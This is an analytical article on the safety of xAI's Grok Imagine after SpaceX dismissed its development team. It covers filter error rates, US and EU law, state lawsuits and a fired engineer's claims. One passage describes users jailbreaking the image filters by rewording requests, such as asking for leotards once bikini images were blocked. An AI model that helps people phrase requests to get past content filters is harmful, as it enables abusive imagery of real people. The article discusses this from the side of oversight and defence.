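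No filter catches everything, and even small error rates matter at Grok Imagine's scale. xAI said in February that users were making about 41 million videos a day. If 1% of those requests were abusive and the filters stopped 99% of them, about 4,100 abusive videos would still get through every day. If the same filters wrongly refused 1% of harmless requests, they would also block about 400,000 of those a day. Someone has to decide how strict the filters should be and keep adjusting them as users' requests change.

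Users also look for wording that gets past the filters, which is called jailbreaking, and share what works. When Grok stopped making bikini pictures but still made leotard pictures, the next fix had to cover leotards without refusing every request for a picture of a gymnast. Engineers have to test each fix against old tricks as well as new ones.

Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Companies must also report child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house when they become aware of it. According to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*, the attorneys general who wrote to xAI in January asked the company to remove such images, act against the users responsible, and let everyone on X decide whether Grok may edit their content.

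Lawyers and regulators ask questions that only engineers can answer, such as which photographs went into the training data or when a filter changed. New Mexico alleges that the company trained Grok on photos from X without telling the people who posted them. The company kept its records, but the layoffs may have removed the people who could explain them.

### Who did this work at SpaceX

It isn't known how much of this work the dismissed team did. The people who trained Grok Imagine's models probably chose the training data and taught the models what to refuse, since both are part of building a model. Other staff at the AI group or X could have handled filters, removal requests and reports to the police.

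Grok's separate safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, according to Vergnolle, who cites internal documents reported by The Washington Post. An outside estimate put Grok's users at 83.5 million a month by the end of that year. So small a team could hardly have covered both the chatbot and the image tool, so product engineers probably did some of the safety work. If so, the layoffs removed part of that work. However, SpaceX may have hired more safety staff after January, which the 2025 figure wouldn't show.

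Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, filed a lawsuit in California in June 2026, a few days before SpaceX's shares began trading. He says xAI fired him for repeatedly warning about safety. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* mentions discriminatory bias among his concerns. 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article, adds that he feared Grok could spread information about weapons of mass destruction. Neither SpaceX nor xAI had commented when the summary was published.

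Kim's case matters because a small team depends heavily on its members speaking up, and if his account is true, the few people left have good reason to keep quiet. It isn't evidence about Grok Imagine's filters, because he left in September 2025, before the flood of images, and his reported concerns weren't about the tool.

### Fewer people and fewer new features

The layoffs could raise the risk because users will go on looking for jailbreaks, and a small crew that also has to fix crashes would take longer to notice and block them. The crew may not know the models well enough to retrain them, so it would have to rely on filters around them. If litigants and regulators demand a lot of documents, the same people may have to find them.

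But new features can do more harm in a week than slow repairs do in months. The flood of images began right after xAI opened picture editing to everyone and Musk advertised it. An unchanged tool is easier to protect because a fix works until someone finds a way around it. Each new model, however, can bring back old faults and needs testing from the beginning. If development has stopped, Grok Imagine also won't produce longer or more lifelike fakes, although users may get them elsewhere.

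Both arguments are probably right about different dangers. Another flood is less likely while nobody is adding features, but known gaps may stay open longer. SpaceX could still create new risks with the existing model, for instance by connecting it to Grok Bot or making it free again.

The number of engineers may matter less than what managers tell them to do. xAI had its full video team in January, when the flood of images occurred. heise online cites a Washington Post report, based on documents and former employees, that the company may have allowed the images on purpose to make X more popular. Virginia similarly alleges that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". If so, more staff wouldn't have helped much.

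A small team can also make a tool much safer if managers accept broad restrictions. Grok Imagine could refuse every uploaded photo that shows a person, which is far easier than judging which edits are harmless. This would block one of its most popular uses, animating pictures of family and friends.

### Whether legal risk helped cause the layoffs

Managers may have considered some of this when they cut the team. They had known since the summer that the EU ban was coming in December, and the Commission's investigation was nine months old. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. If the Commission counted all of SpaceX's revenue at the third quarter's rate, the maximum would be about $3.5 billion. In September, SpaceX had also closed its AI companions project, another consumer product that could get it into trouble over children. New Mexico's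 complaint includes allegations about emotionally responsive chats that attract underage users.

No known report supports this explanation. The November accounts connect the layoffs with coding tools, Grok Bot and the money SpaceX could earn from its chips. The retellings include very little of Mike Nicolls' memo to staff, so it might mention legal risk. The three state lawsuits came after the layoffs, so they can't have caused them unless SpaceX knew the suits were coming.

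SpaceX's actions also fit a legal motive badly. Dismissing developers doesn't cancel claims over old images, and every new image can lead to another claim while the tool is open. A company that mainly feared the courts would more likely have shut the tool, blocked edits of real people or withdrawn from the EU, and kept the engineers who could explain its safeguards. xAI instead went to court in July to stop Minnesota's ban, then released a new image editor in August. Legal trouble may have made Grok Imagine harder to justify when managers compared it with other products, but it is a weak explanation for cutting the team and leaving the tool running.
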